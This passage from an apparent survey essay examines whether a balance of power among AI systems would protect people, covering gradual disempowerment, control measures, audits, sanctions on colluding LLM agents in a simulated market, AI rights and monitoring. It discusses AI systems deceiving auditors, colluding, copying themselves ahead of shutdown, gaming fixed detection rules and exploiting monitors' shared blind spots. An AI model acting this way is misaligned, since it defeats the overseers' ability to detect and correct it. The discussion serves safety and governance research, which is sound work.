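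A general strike similarly puts pressure on a government by reducing its tax revenue. In an economy that produces 100 units of output a day, a 30 per cent tax raises 30 units. If 60 per cent of the work needs people and the machines keep running, a strike at first costs the government 18 of those 30 units a day. If only 5 per cent of the work needs people, the loss is 1.5 units a day, which the government could cover by borrowing for a long time.

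Workers can also lose bargaining power while keeping their jobs. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) cites Marx's observation that machinery made employers less dependent on specialised skills. Once workers lost their monopoly on expertise, their bargaining power fell and their conditions worsened. Employment figures can therefore stay high even after workers' threat to walk out has become much weaker.

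### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. In their view, economies, states and cultures remain fairly well aligned partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to function, which restrains them even when nobody is steering. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

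People supply most of the economy's work and demand. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP. Cafés serve people because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI systems did the work instead, people would lose their wages, and companies might earn more by building data centres than by feeding people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy, though they might be richer than they are now. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A household whose income doubled while the price of land and energy tripled could buy a third less of both, even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

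States need people to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and write and apply the law. If a government badly mistreats the population it recruits its soldiers from, those soldiers may refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow it. Automated forces would remove that risk, at least if the government could control them. AI systems that drafted and interpreted laws might also produce rules that nobody could follow without AI help.

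Culture has also depended on people. Ideas and customs have always spread through them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, pass on and select ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say, but Sydney is an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. An ideology that spread this way could harm people much more than older ones did and still survive.

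*Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons to doubt that these institutions would correct one another, for instance through voters forcing the state to tax AI companies and support people who had lost their jobs. Influence between institutions can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. State support can also move the problem rather than solve it, because people would come to depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. And the same incentives to replace people operate in all three areas at once, much as the shared faults discussed earlier can make several AI systems fail together.

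Influence between institutions has sometimes helped people a great deal, however, which weakens the point about influence. Labour movements, for example, used votes to win economic rights. Institutions may also change at different speeds, so a parliament that still depends on voters could legislate before most jobs disappear. Even Kulveit and colleagues think it is not too late to intervene.

### Armies, unrest and the vote

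If rulers grant rights because they need people, political rights should have spread when that need was greatest. Mass armies seem an obvious case. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) argues that such armies need soldiers willing to fight hard, and that rulers can motivate them by extending the vote, since a democracy will redistribute wealth in the soldiers' favour. In this theory, rulers do this mostly when the foreign threat is moderate. They need not offer anything if the threat is small, and if it is extreme, people will believe a promise of redistribution even without the vote. Vesperoni, in *Democracy and International Conflict*, suggests a different motive. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax cost of weapons, so an elite that lets them decide military spending may get a better-armed country.

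The evidence supports a limited connection. *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, compares countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made men more likely to gain the vote, but only in wartime, when conscripts were mobilised. It had no other relationship with democratisation.

Fear of revolution has stronger support as a cause of wider voting rights. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each government would have felt. They found robust evidence that this fear widened voting rights, and some evidence that war did. *Conquered or Granted?*, using global data, also finds that poorer men won the vote by threatening revolution, but that women mostly gained it because politicians expected to benefit at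 elections. So people have also gained rights through competition within the elite, without threatening anyone.

This suggests that strikes and unrest did more than military service to win political rights, and AI could weaken both. Carvalho argues that European elites gave up wealth and power partly because riots and strikes disrupted production, which would matter less if machines did the work. Governments could also use AI to suppress dissent, or let endless virtual entertainment distract people from protesting.

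Technology has already removed one source of leverage, the state's need for mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* examines 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and finds that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, while precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. Yet when Britain and the United States stopped conscripting soldiers, in the early 1960s and in 1973, neither took back the vote. Rights can therefore outlast the need that helped to create them. This is encouraging, but both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so nobody has tested how long rights last when a government doesn't need its citizens for anything.

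### States that live on rents

Countries that depend on oil revenue come closest to such a test. Political scientists call them rentier states, because the government gets most of its income from selling a resource instead of taxing its citizens' work. It can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument that every industry could resemble oil extraction, because anyone with capital could rent AI workers and produce wealth without human labour.

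*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to provide jobs, schools and hospitals. Their citizens are a good example of relative disempowerment because they have far more money than power, though even these governments still need human soldiers and officials.

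Researchers also dispute how much harm oil does to democracy. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after governments took control of their oil from foreign companies in the 1970s. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Its example gives some reason to build strong institutions before AI revenue arrives.

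*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they rule by threatening people and cannot threaten an AI system into obedience. They would also have many more redundant and angry citizens. If so, a dictator could lose control without the citizens gaining any, since the AI system would have no more reason to obey them than to obey the dictator.

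### How competition removes people from decisions

Competition alone could reduce human bargaining power, even if no misaligned system plans to disempower anyone. Hendrycks imagines companies that check their AI systems' work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money and the companies drop them. They then give the systems vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to do the same fall behind.

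Andrew Critch tells a longer version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that adopt it make deals faster. The most automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can easily show a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and the companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

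Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and regulators adapt instead of being left behind, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the others have to follow. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will still get there if one of them wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. Stopping one company would not stop the process, because another would take over its role.

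It isn't clear why companies would work against their own shareholders if their AI systems were aligned. A loyal AI chief executive could earn as much as any rival and then spend the profits on whatever the shareholders wanted, including clean water. This outcome is more plausible if human control slows companies down. Directors might tell the AI chief executive to stop consulting them because the meetings delay every deal, while wishing that all their rivals' directors would keep meeting. The system would be following its instructions, but the directors would gradually lose the ability to correct it.

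Keeping people alive therefore puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than letting them make the decisions. Suppose two companies start out equally large, and one grows by 15 per cent a year without human approval while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the automated company has 71 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 50 years it has 90 per cent. If supporting people only slowed a company's growth to 9.9 per cent while an equally large rival grew by 10 per cent, it would still have about 48 per cent of their combined wealth after a century. Companies might be able to keep supporting people under competition even if they couldn't keep them in charge.

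Companies need people to buy their products, but this only weakly restrains them from replacing workers with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why. When a company replaces a worker, it keeps all of the savings, but the worker's lost spending hurts every company that sold to them. If there are ten equal companies, and a layoff saves the employer 20 but removes 50 of spending, the employer loses only 5 in sales. The other nine lose 45 between them. Each company gains by automating, but together they can be worse off. An agreement between an employer and its own workers can't solve this, because most of the damage falls on other companies, and an agreement among all the companies tends to break down. In the paper's model, the problem grows with the number of companies. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of demand itself, so in this respect a multipolar economy restrains automation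 less than a unipolar one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the case for gradual disempowerment even stronger than its authors do, points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process does not require AI systems to disobey their instructions, revolt or collude. This is a serious problem for the argument in four premises, because a balance of power is meant to stop a bid for dominance, and here nobody makes one. The other AI systems would have nothing to oppose, and the more closely matched they were, the riskier it would be for any of them to wait for a human decision.

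### How much leverage people have lost so far

American workers' share of income was falling well before chatbots existed. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), it fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues, using a different data series, describe the share as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. Automation is one possible cause of the fall, along with weaker unions and changes in how markets work.

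Workers need not become poorer when labour's share of income falls. The same 2026 paper estimates that further automation would raise average wages while labour's share continued to shrink. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) helps explain how. Near full automation in its model, labour income depends on how much work still needs people, multiplied by how productive everything around them is. If output grew by 15 per cent a year while labour's share shrank by a tenth each year, total wages would rise by 3.5 per cent a year. After 24 years, workers would earn more than twice as much as before, but their share would have fallen from 60 per cent to just under 5, and a strike would cause very little disruption.

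Studies of employment have found little sign of such a change. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. But the same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll data that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen relative to that of other workers. Employment of older people in the same jobs had not. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain some of the fall.

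These results are compatible if companies have slowed their hiring of beginners without dismissing many experienced staff. If so, labour remains a powerful source of leverage, and a general strike would still be devastating. But the Danish study covers chatbots up to 2024, before agents could work alone for long, so it is a poor guide to the effects of more capable systems. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes preliminary evidence that AI affects both routine and non-routine mental work, which would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into than earlier automation did. This evidence shows which tasks AI might change, but not how many people will lose their jobs.

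People might also keep their jobs but have little control because they no longer make the decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for cases in which relying on AI could distort a person's view of reality or lead them to make value judgements that are not really their own. It warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing results that reflect human values less well.

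### What people could still trade, own and vote for

Economists' standard reply to fears that machines will make people useless is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. If an AI system can write 100 reports or repair ten machines in an hour, it gives up ten reports for each repair. A person who can write one report or repair one machine in an hour gives up only one. Both sides gain if the person makes repairs and the AI system provides between one and ten reports in exchange for each.

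This shows that trade is possible, but not that people can live on what they earn from it. If the owner can run more copies of the AI system for 2 dollars an hour each, a repair costs 20 cents, so the person can't charge more than 20 cents for an hour's work. Comparative advantage protects wages much better when AI labour is scarce than when anyone can add more of it. Carvalho adds that people may stop learning skills once AI outperforms them, which would reduce even the advantages they have. People also have little leverage, because an AI system that loses a human trading partner loses only those 20 cents. They would also need someone to enforce their contracts and protect the land and energy they depend on, which human judges and police officers do now.

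Owning capital is a more promising way to share in the gains. If people owned all the AI systems, they could live on the profits and, in principle, tell the systems what to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that capital and land are distributed much less equally than income. Someone who began without shares would also find it increasingly hard to catch up through work. A government could address this by giving everyone shares, but keeping control of them is harder. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs whose businesses grew faster. Mowshowitz also doubts that people would keep control of every AI system, because he expects many owners to let theirs act independently. And if machines kept the share registers and guarded the data centres, ownership would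 depend on the machines respecting it, and Assadi and his critics disagree about whether they would.

Of people's sources of bargaining power, voting depends least on their economic usefulness. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and could direct support to those who lose their jobs. Retired people, for example, do little paid work and rarely strike, yet governments in many democracies protect their pensions because they vote. Even Mowshowitz, who is otherwise pessimistic, doubts that representation depends much on paying taxes.

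But pensioners can rely on younger officials who count the ballots and pay the money, and on soldiers who would probably not help a government that cancelled elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep the vote while real power moves to automated processes that operate without regard for them. Officials see human deliberation as slow and hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skill to challenge those decisions, which makes it seem reasonable to hand over even more. An election could still change the government, but the new ministers might be unable to change much else, because if the automated agencies ignored their orders, they would have no human officials or soldiers to enforce them.

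The last reply, which Kulveit and colleagues include among their proposals, is to give each person an AI delegate that understands their interests and works as fast as its rivals. A delegate could keep up with markets and laws that its owner could not, which would make it easier to keep people involved without slowing everything down. But the other systems would still have to keep the bargains it made, and an owner with no other leverage could not punish them for cheating, or punish the delegate for betraying its owner. A delegate that was both loyal and strong enough to enforce its own bargains would make its owner a real part of the balance of power. However, like Parekh's personal agents, it would already be aligned, which the strong claim can't assume.

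## Rules and institutions meant to make the balance protect people

An AI agent that bargains well for its owner may still need someone to enforce the bargain. Many supporters of a multipolar world accept this and don't expect a safe balance to arise on its own. They propose authorities, auditors, coalitions or legal rights that would give AI systems reasons not to harm people. Any such plan has to specify who checks whom and what the checkers gain by it. It also needs enforcers, and it may have to work even if they are AI systems themselves.

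### Many overlapping authorities

Leibo and colleagues base their plan on four design principles:

- Contextual grounding gives a system information about the setting it works in, such as people's roles, local customs and current events.
- Community customisation lets each community shape the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation means that a system keeps learning from approval and punishment after its release.
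- Polycentric governance divides decisions about acceptable behaviour among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with defined responsibilities.

Grounding, customisation and adaptation mainly help AI systems behave suitably in different places. Polycentric governance matters most against a bid for dominance, because it determines who may stop a system. In the electricity example, the grid operator might have the power to disconnect A, a regulator might fine A's owner, and the company that rents computers to A might end the lease. Each could act without the others' permission, so A would have to deceive or buy off all three.

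Leibo and colleagues want feedback that grows stronger under attack, and authorities could help build it by comparing their findings. Suppose five authorities judge A's conduct separately, and A has a 50 per cent chance of deceiving each one. If the chances are independent, A deceives all five only about 3 per cent of the time, and any authority it fails to deceive alerts the others. But if all five use the same AI model to read A's records, one trick may deceive them all, and A could succeed half the time.

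The authorities also need a reason to do the work instead of leaving it to others, as threatened states often did. Leibo and colleagues discuss this free-rider problem and the difficulty of getting anyone to go first, and think alignment researchers have neglected both. They suggest that a solution may require rewarding those who contribute and penalizing those who don't, which someone would again have to enforce.

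Some AI agents already operate with very few such rules or institutions. OpenClaw is free software for running agents, many of which meet on Moltbook, an agent social network with more than 770,000 registered accounts. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) compares OpenClaw and the services around it with a list of 64 functions, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what a society needs. At most 19 per cent of the functions were present, and nothing coordinated them. The percentage depends heavily on Parsons's theory, and a network of agents may not need everything that a human society does. But attackers planted 1,184 malicious add-ons, which is good evidence that the network lacked basic policing.

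### Public AI systems as auditors

Human regulators may be too slow to check what AI systems do. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose that governments run AI systems with openly stated values, such as transparency, equity and due process. These systems would check those run by private companies and other branches of government, and those would check them in return. A labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring program disadvantages particular groups. A court's AI might examine whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they suggest, a securities regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI-assisted trading platforms.

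Evans and colleagues argue that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They want similar roles for AI systems, with people continuing to hold some of them, so that the arrangement doesn't depend on every AI being virtuous.

Clear roles help, but courts also depend on the judges' motives. A judge can lose the job for taking bribes, and most judges care about their reputation. Madison similarly counted on officials who wanted to defend their own office. An AI auditor has no such motive unless its developers manage to give it one, which is what alignment research is trying to do. If the labour department's auditor only appeared to value due process, its position would make it more dangerous, because companies would have to open their records to it.

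Governments would also probably buy their AI auditors from the same few developers whose systems they wanted to audit. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and models that grade other models tend to favour those that resemble them. A government could reduce this problem by testing how much each candidate auditor's errors overlap with those of the systems it would examine. Even after a perfect audit, somebody would still have to fine the company or stop the program.

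### A coalition against any power-seeker

Dan Hendrycks proposed a more forceful check in 2023. He drew on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that people often band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, and that weapons made this easier by letting a weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks wants AI systems, with human help, to form a similar coalition, which he calls an AI Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective power that keeps order.

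The coalition's members would check one another, and each would be protected from domination. Unlike the alliances against Qin, the coalition would exist before a threat appeared, with agreed ways to communicate and act. Hendrycks thinks developers should build the technical means for this early, because security is hard to add later. The internet's designers left it out at first, and engineers have been patching the gaps for decades.

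Hendrycks himself warns that a coalition is useless if one system is stronger than all the others combined, and that power is often very unevenly distributed. Suppose five systems have strengths of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, each half as strong as the one above it. The four weaker systems add up to 15, so they lose even if they all unite. If each system is instead 60 per cent as strong as the one above it, and the leader has a strength of 100, the other four have about 131 between them and can win. The second and third systems have only 96 together, so they still need at least one of the two weakest to join them.

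Hendrycks's most serious warning is that the coalition could turn against people, because whatever helps AI systems unite against a rogue system also helps them collude. The Hugging Face attack was a small example, since the agents could have used a message board to share warnings but mostly used it to divide up the work. Hendrycks therefore says the coalition must not be fully independent of people, and compares the relationship he wants to that between corals and the algae living inside them. The coral shelters the algae, and the algae can give the coral up to 90 per cent of the organic material they produce.

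Unlike the coral, people might have little to offer in return. Developers could build AI systems that can't function unless people are doing well, but Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that escape such restrictions. He suggests that this artificial dependence might still help until relations between people and AI settle down. On balance, he finds it plausible that a group of AI systems with different goals would be less risky than one powerful system. That view supports the weak claim, but his warnings make the coalition a poor basis for the strong one.

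### Sanctions in a simulated market

None of these three plans comes with a test. A group of researchers in Italy and the Netherlands has tested the narrower idea of changing what AI agents gain from misconduct, rather than changing their goals. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't rely on training alone, because a model may acquire goals they didn't intend or ignore safety rules under pressure. Agents that behave well individually can also drift into collusion when they interact.

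One proposed remedy is a governance graph, a public, machine-readable set of rules for a group of agents. It lists the states an agent can be in, such as good standing, warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them. It also specifies the evidence needed for each move, the penalty that follows, and how an agent can return to good standing.

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a governance graph in simulated Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce rather than what price to charge. The more the firms produce in total, the lower the price for all of it.

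The simulation had two firms and two products, and the firms could collude without communicating if each left one product to the other. The researchers set out to reproduce a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was 100 dollars minus half a dollar for every unit sold. If each firm can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs, competing in both products leads to a price of about 63 dollars and earns each firm about 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm sells only its lower-cost product, the price rises to 70 dollars and each earns 1,800 dollars a round, about 356 dollars more.

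A penalty deters collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

where *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of that penalty and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. A fine of 35 per cent of profits would cost a colluding firm 630 dollars, so it would be enough if the firm expected to pay it at least 56 per cent of the time. A fine of 100 per cent would be enough at about 20 per cent. The agents don't need to think collusion is wrong, only to care about their profits.

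In the experiment, one program searched the public record of each firm's output for signs of collusion, such as firms changing their output together or each product having one dominant seller. A second program applied the penalties, made only the moves the graph allowed, and logged each one. Fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profits, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Two rounds of good behaviour earned a credit that could reduce a later fine. A suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds, but otherwise the programs never altered a firm's decisions. Each round, both firms received a notice of their own and their rival's status, with advice on how to recover.

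The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs used the same model for both firms, and three used two different models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 with the governance graph. They scored each simulation from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms had divided the market compared with ordinary competition.

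| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, but with two GPT-5 Mini firms the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching ones, which is further evidence that using models from different companies doesn't by itself stop them from acting together.

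Reading the rules was usually not enough to make the agents obey them. Across the 90 governed runs, the programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs needed no action. No run scored 0. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm faced fines of 100 per cent of its profits in round 25 and still hadn't completed a clean round.

This is good evidence that penalties can restrain agents that ignore a written rule, but it is limited. The program that detected collusion used two of the same measures as the final score, concentration and specialisation, so agents could improve their scores by learning what the program looked for, even if they found another way to keep prices high. The notices also advised agents to diversify, but that can't explain the whole effect, because the written ban told them not to specialise and hardly worked. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that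 fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming, and want to test larger markets and firms that can talk to each other.

A bigger limitation is that the agents couldn't hide their production, refuse to pay or attack the program that fined them. A system seeking dominance would try all three.

### Making peace pay

Fines worked in the experiment because the agents had profits to lose. Outside a simulation, the law could give AI systems something to lose by letting them own property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose this to prevent war between AI systems and people. They argue that under today's law the two sides will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to permanently disempower or destroy the other.

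Their remedy is to give AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then make many small, repeated deals that benefit both. The invented payoffs below show how this could change the game, with the people's payoff first in each pair:

| People | AI system | Without rights | With rights |
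|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Keeps the peace | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |
| Keep the peace | Attacks | 0, 40 | 0, 40 |
| Attack | Keep the peace | 40, 0 | 40, 0 |
| Attack | Attacks | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

Without rights, the AI system gets 40 instead of 30 by attacking if people are peaceful, and 10 instead of 0 if they attack. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 10 each. If rights make trade possible, each side gains 2 a year from it. If each side values a gain next year at 90 per cent of the same gain this year, all future trade is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. Peace is then worth 30 + 20 = 50 to each side, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner for 40.

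Rights don't guarantee peace, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* describes the confrontation as this kind of game from the outset, with a peaceful outcome and a violent one, each of which can sustain itself. In the table, an AI system should keep the peace only if it thinks people are less than 50 per cent likely to attack.

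Peace also becomes fragile if the gains from trade shrink. If trade is worth 1.2 a year to the AI system instead of 2, peace is worth 42 to it, and it should attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that people will. If trade is worth less than 1 a year, the system does better to attack whatever people do. This could well happen as AI systems come to need human labour less. People might be gaining more than ever from trade by then, but the AI system's reason to keep the peace is its own gain. If people saw this coming, they would have a reason to attack early, while they could still win.

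Supporters can reply that AI systems would also trade with one another. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that legal rights would protect AI systems from one another as well as from people. A system that broke the law by attacking people might lose its trade with other AI systems, which could be worth far more than its trade with people. But this threat protects people only if the other systems punish attacks on people as they would punish attacks on themselves, and that assumption is the most disputed step in Assadi's argument for AI property rights.

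AI rights could also make it harder to stop a dangerous system. *Against Coercion* would give each AI system a right to own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. Switching a system off against its will would then be very hard to justify. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds by extending principles from human-rights law, which weighs rights against one another and requires due process when the state limits them. For example, a court might order a shutdown after a fair hearing. But a misaligned system could copy itself elsewhere before the hearing, so officials would probably need the power to shut it down first and hold the hearing afterwards.

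Hendrycks would rather not give AI systems rights for several decades, because he thinks rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems spread. The right to own property could also help a system prepare a bid for dominance. In the electricity example, A had to buy power plants under false names. With that right, it could buy them under its own name, which would make the purchases easier to notice but harder to stop. Limits on how much one system may own would help, as antitrust law does with companies, but only if a regulator could enforce them.

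### A delegate for every person

Rights for AI systems would help people only if people could bargain with those systems, and most people would need an AI delegate to do so. In the electricity example, each household could tell its delegate how much it can pay and which hours it can do without power. The delegates would then compare offers, read the contracts and look for other households that want the same terms.

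The greatest advantage of AI delegates would probably be their ability to act together. A supplier loses almost nothing when one household leaves. If 2 million of its 5 million customers have delegates that can agree to switch them on the same day, it could lose 40 per cent of its household sales. Organising that many people by hand would take months, and many would drop out. The delegates would restrain suppliers on behalf of the households, and the threat of leaving would work for as long as suppliers needed the households' money.

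Delegates could also reproduce existing inequalities or add new ones. Wealthier people might buy better negotiators and get better terms at everyone else's expense. If most delegates were copies of one model, a supplier that found a weakness in it could exploit millions of households at once. Delegates might also collude with the suppliers' systems, as pricing agents have colluded in experiments. Their owners would have trouble telling a bad deal from the best one available.

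Public rules could reduce some of these risks. A government could provide a good basic delegate for everyone, require several independent designs, and let owners have a second system review important deals. The reviewer should not be able to profit from a bad deal, or it would have the same incentive to betray the owner as the delegate does. These rules would not make delegates loyal, but a disloyal one would have to get important deals past a reviewer.

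### When the enforcers are AI systems

All these plans need someone who can penalise a powerful system. People can do this now because they run the courts and data centres. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) favours cooperation between people and AI but warns that people will be unable to enforce agreements once AI surpasses them. It adds that current AI development lacks conditions for stable cooperation, partly because developers can't see their systems' goals clearly. In its view, the systems also have no reason to believe that people will look after their welfare, and no recourse if people break an agreement.

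If people can't enforce the rules, they will need AI systems to do it for them. Those systems must have the goal of enforcing the rules, or at least enforce them reliably even when they would benefit from not doing so. A second group of AI systems could supervise the first, but then somebody would have to supervise the second group. An institution can therefore reduce the number of systems that need to be aligned, but it can't reduce it to zero once people can no longer enforce the rules themselves. This is a serious objection to the strong claim, which is supposed to hold even if nobody solves alignment.

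The best reply is that enforcers may not need to be fully aligned, or even very reliable. Suppose three monitors each catch 60 per cent of plots. If they fail independently, all three miss a plot only 6.4 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, a system gained from plotting against people only if its chance of success was above 30 per cent, and three such monitors could push the chance well below that. Property rights could also help by making honest work more valuable. Doubling its value would raise the threshold to 60 per cent.

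Shared weaknesses make this less reassuring. Suppose none of the monitors can detect one kind of plot, which makes up 20 per cent of the total. If each monitor still catches 60 per cent of all plots, the three together miss about 21 per cent. That average is still below the 30 per cent threshold, but a system that knew about the blind spot would choose that kind of plot every time and could expect to succeed.

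A partly reliable monitor is most useful against misconduct that takes many steps. If a system has to make 60 secret purchases and a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each one, it will detect at least one about 95 per cent of the time. But if the system needs only a single cyberattack, the same monitor will miss it 95 per cent of the time. Penalties can also come too late. In the Cournot experiment, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. That delay is acceptable when the harm is a few rounds of high prices, but not when the offender may have disabled the enforcer by then.

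Some enforcers can be simple programs. Those in the Cournot experiment followed fixed rules, so their loyalty was not in doubt. But a capable system can study fixed rules and find ways around them, and a monitor sophisticated enough to keep up may also have its own reasons to cheat. People could use both, with simple programs to limit spending and computing time, and more sophisticated systems that could report unusual behaviour but would have no power to act on it.

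People would then have to act on the alarms. They can do so only while they control something that AI systems need, such as the power supply to data centres, and can cope with the consequences of cutting it off.
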